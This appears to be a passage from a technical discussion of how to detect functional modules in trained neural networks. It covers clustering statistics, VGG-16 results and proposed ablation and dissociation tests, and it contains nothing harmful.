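A screen helps more when more of its candidates are worth examining. If the pieces that stand out all rank first among their random groups, and the rest behave like random groups, a Fisher statistic of 1.50 means that about a fifth of the pieces stand out, and VGG-16's 2.54 means that nearly 60% do. By chance, one piece in 20 would rank first. The estimates of a fifth and 60% are rough because many different sets of ranks give the same statistic. For screening, the number of pieces that beat all their random groups would be a more useful figure to publish than the statistic.

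Screening by structure also misses some functional organization. In the networks of Tomoda and colleagues, two groups that handled separate signals had a structural score of only 0.013 when trained without an L2 term, so an analyst who looked only for strong divisions in the weights would have missed them. The same analyst would also have missed the directions that Saha and colleagues isolated.

Each candidate module needs to be tested independently of the clustering that identified it. Switching off a whole cluster, across all its layers, would show whether it matters as a unit. A double dissociation between two clusters would be evidence that they have separate functions. Running a cluster with its inputs from other clusters held at their average values would show whether it can work alone. Passing all three tests would justify inferring function from wiring for that cluster, and the share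 of clusters that pass would measure how far an analyst can trust the wiring elsewhere in the network.
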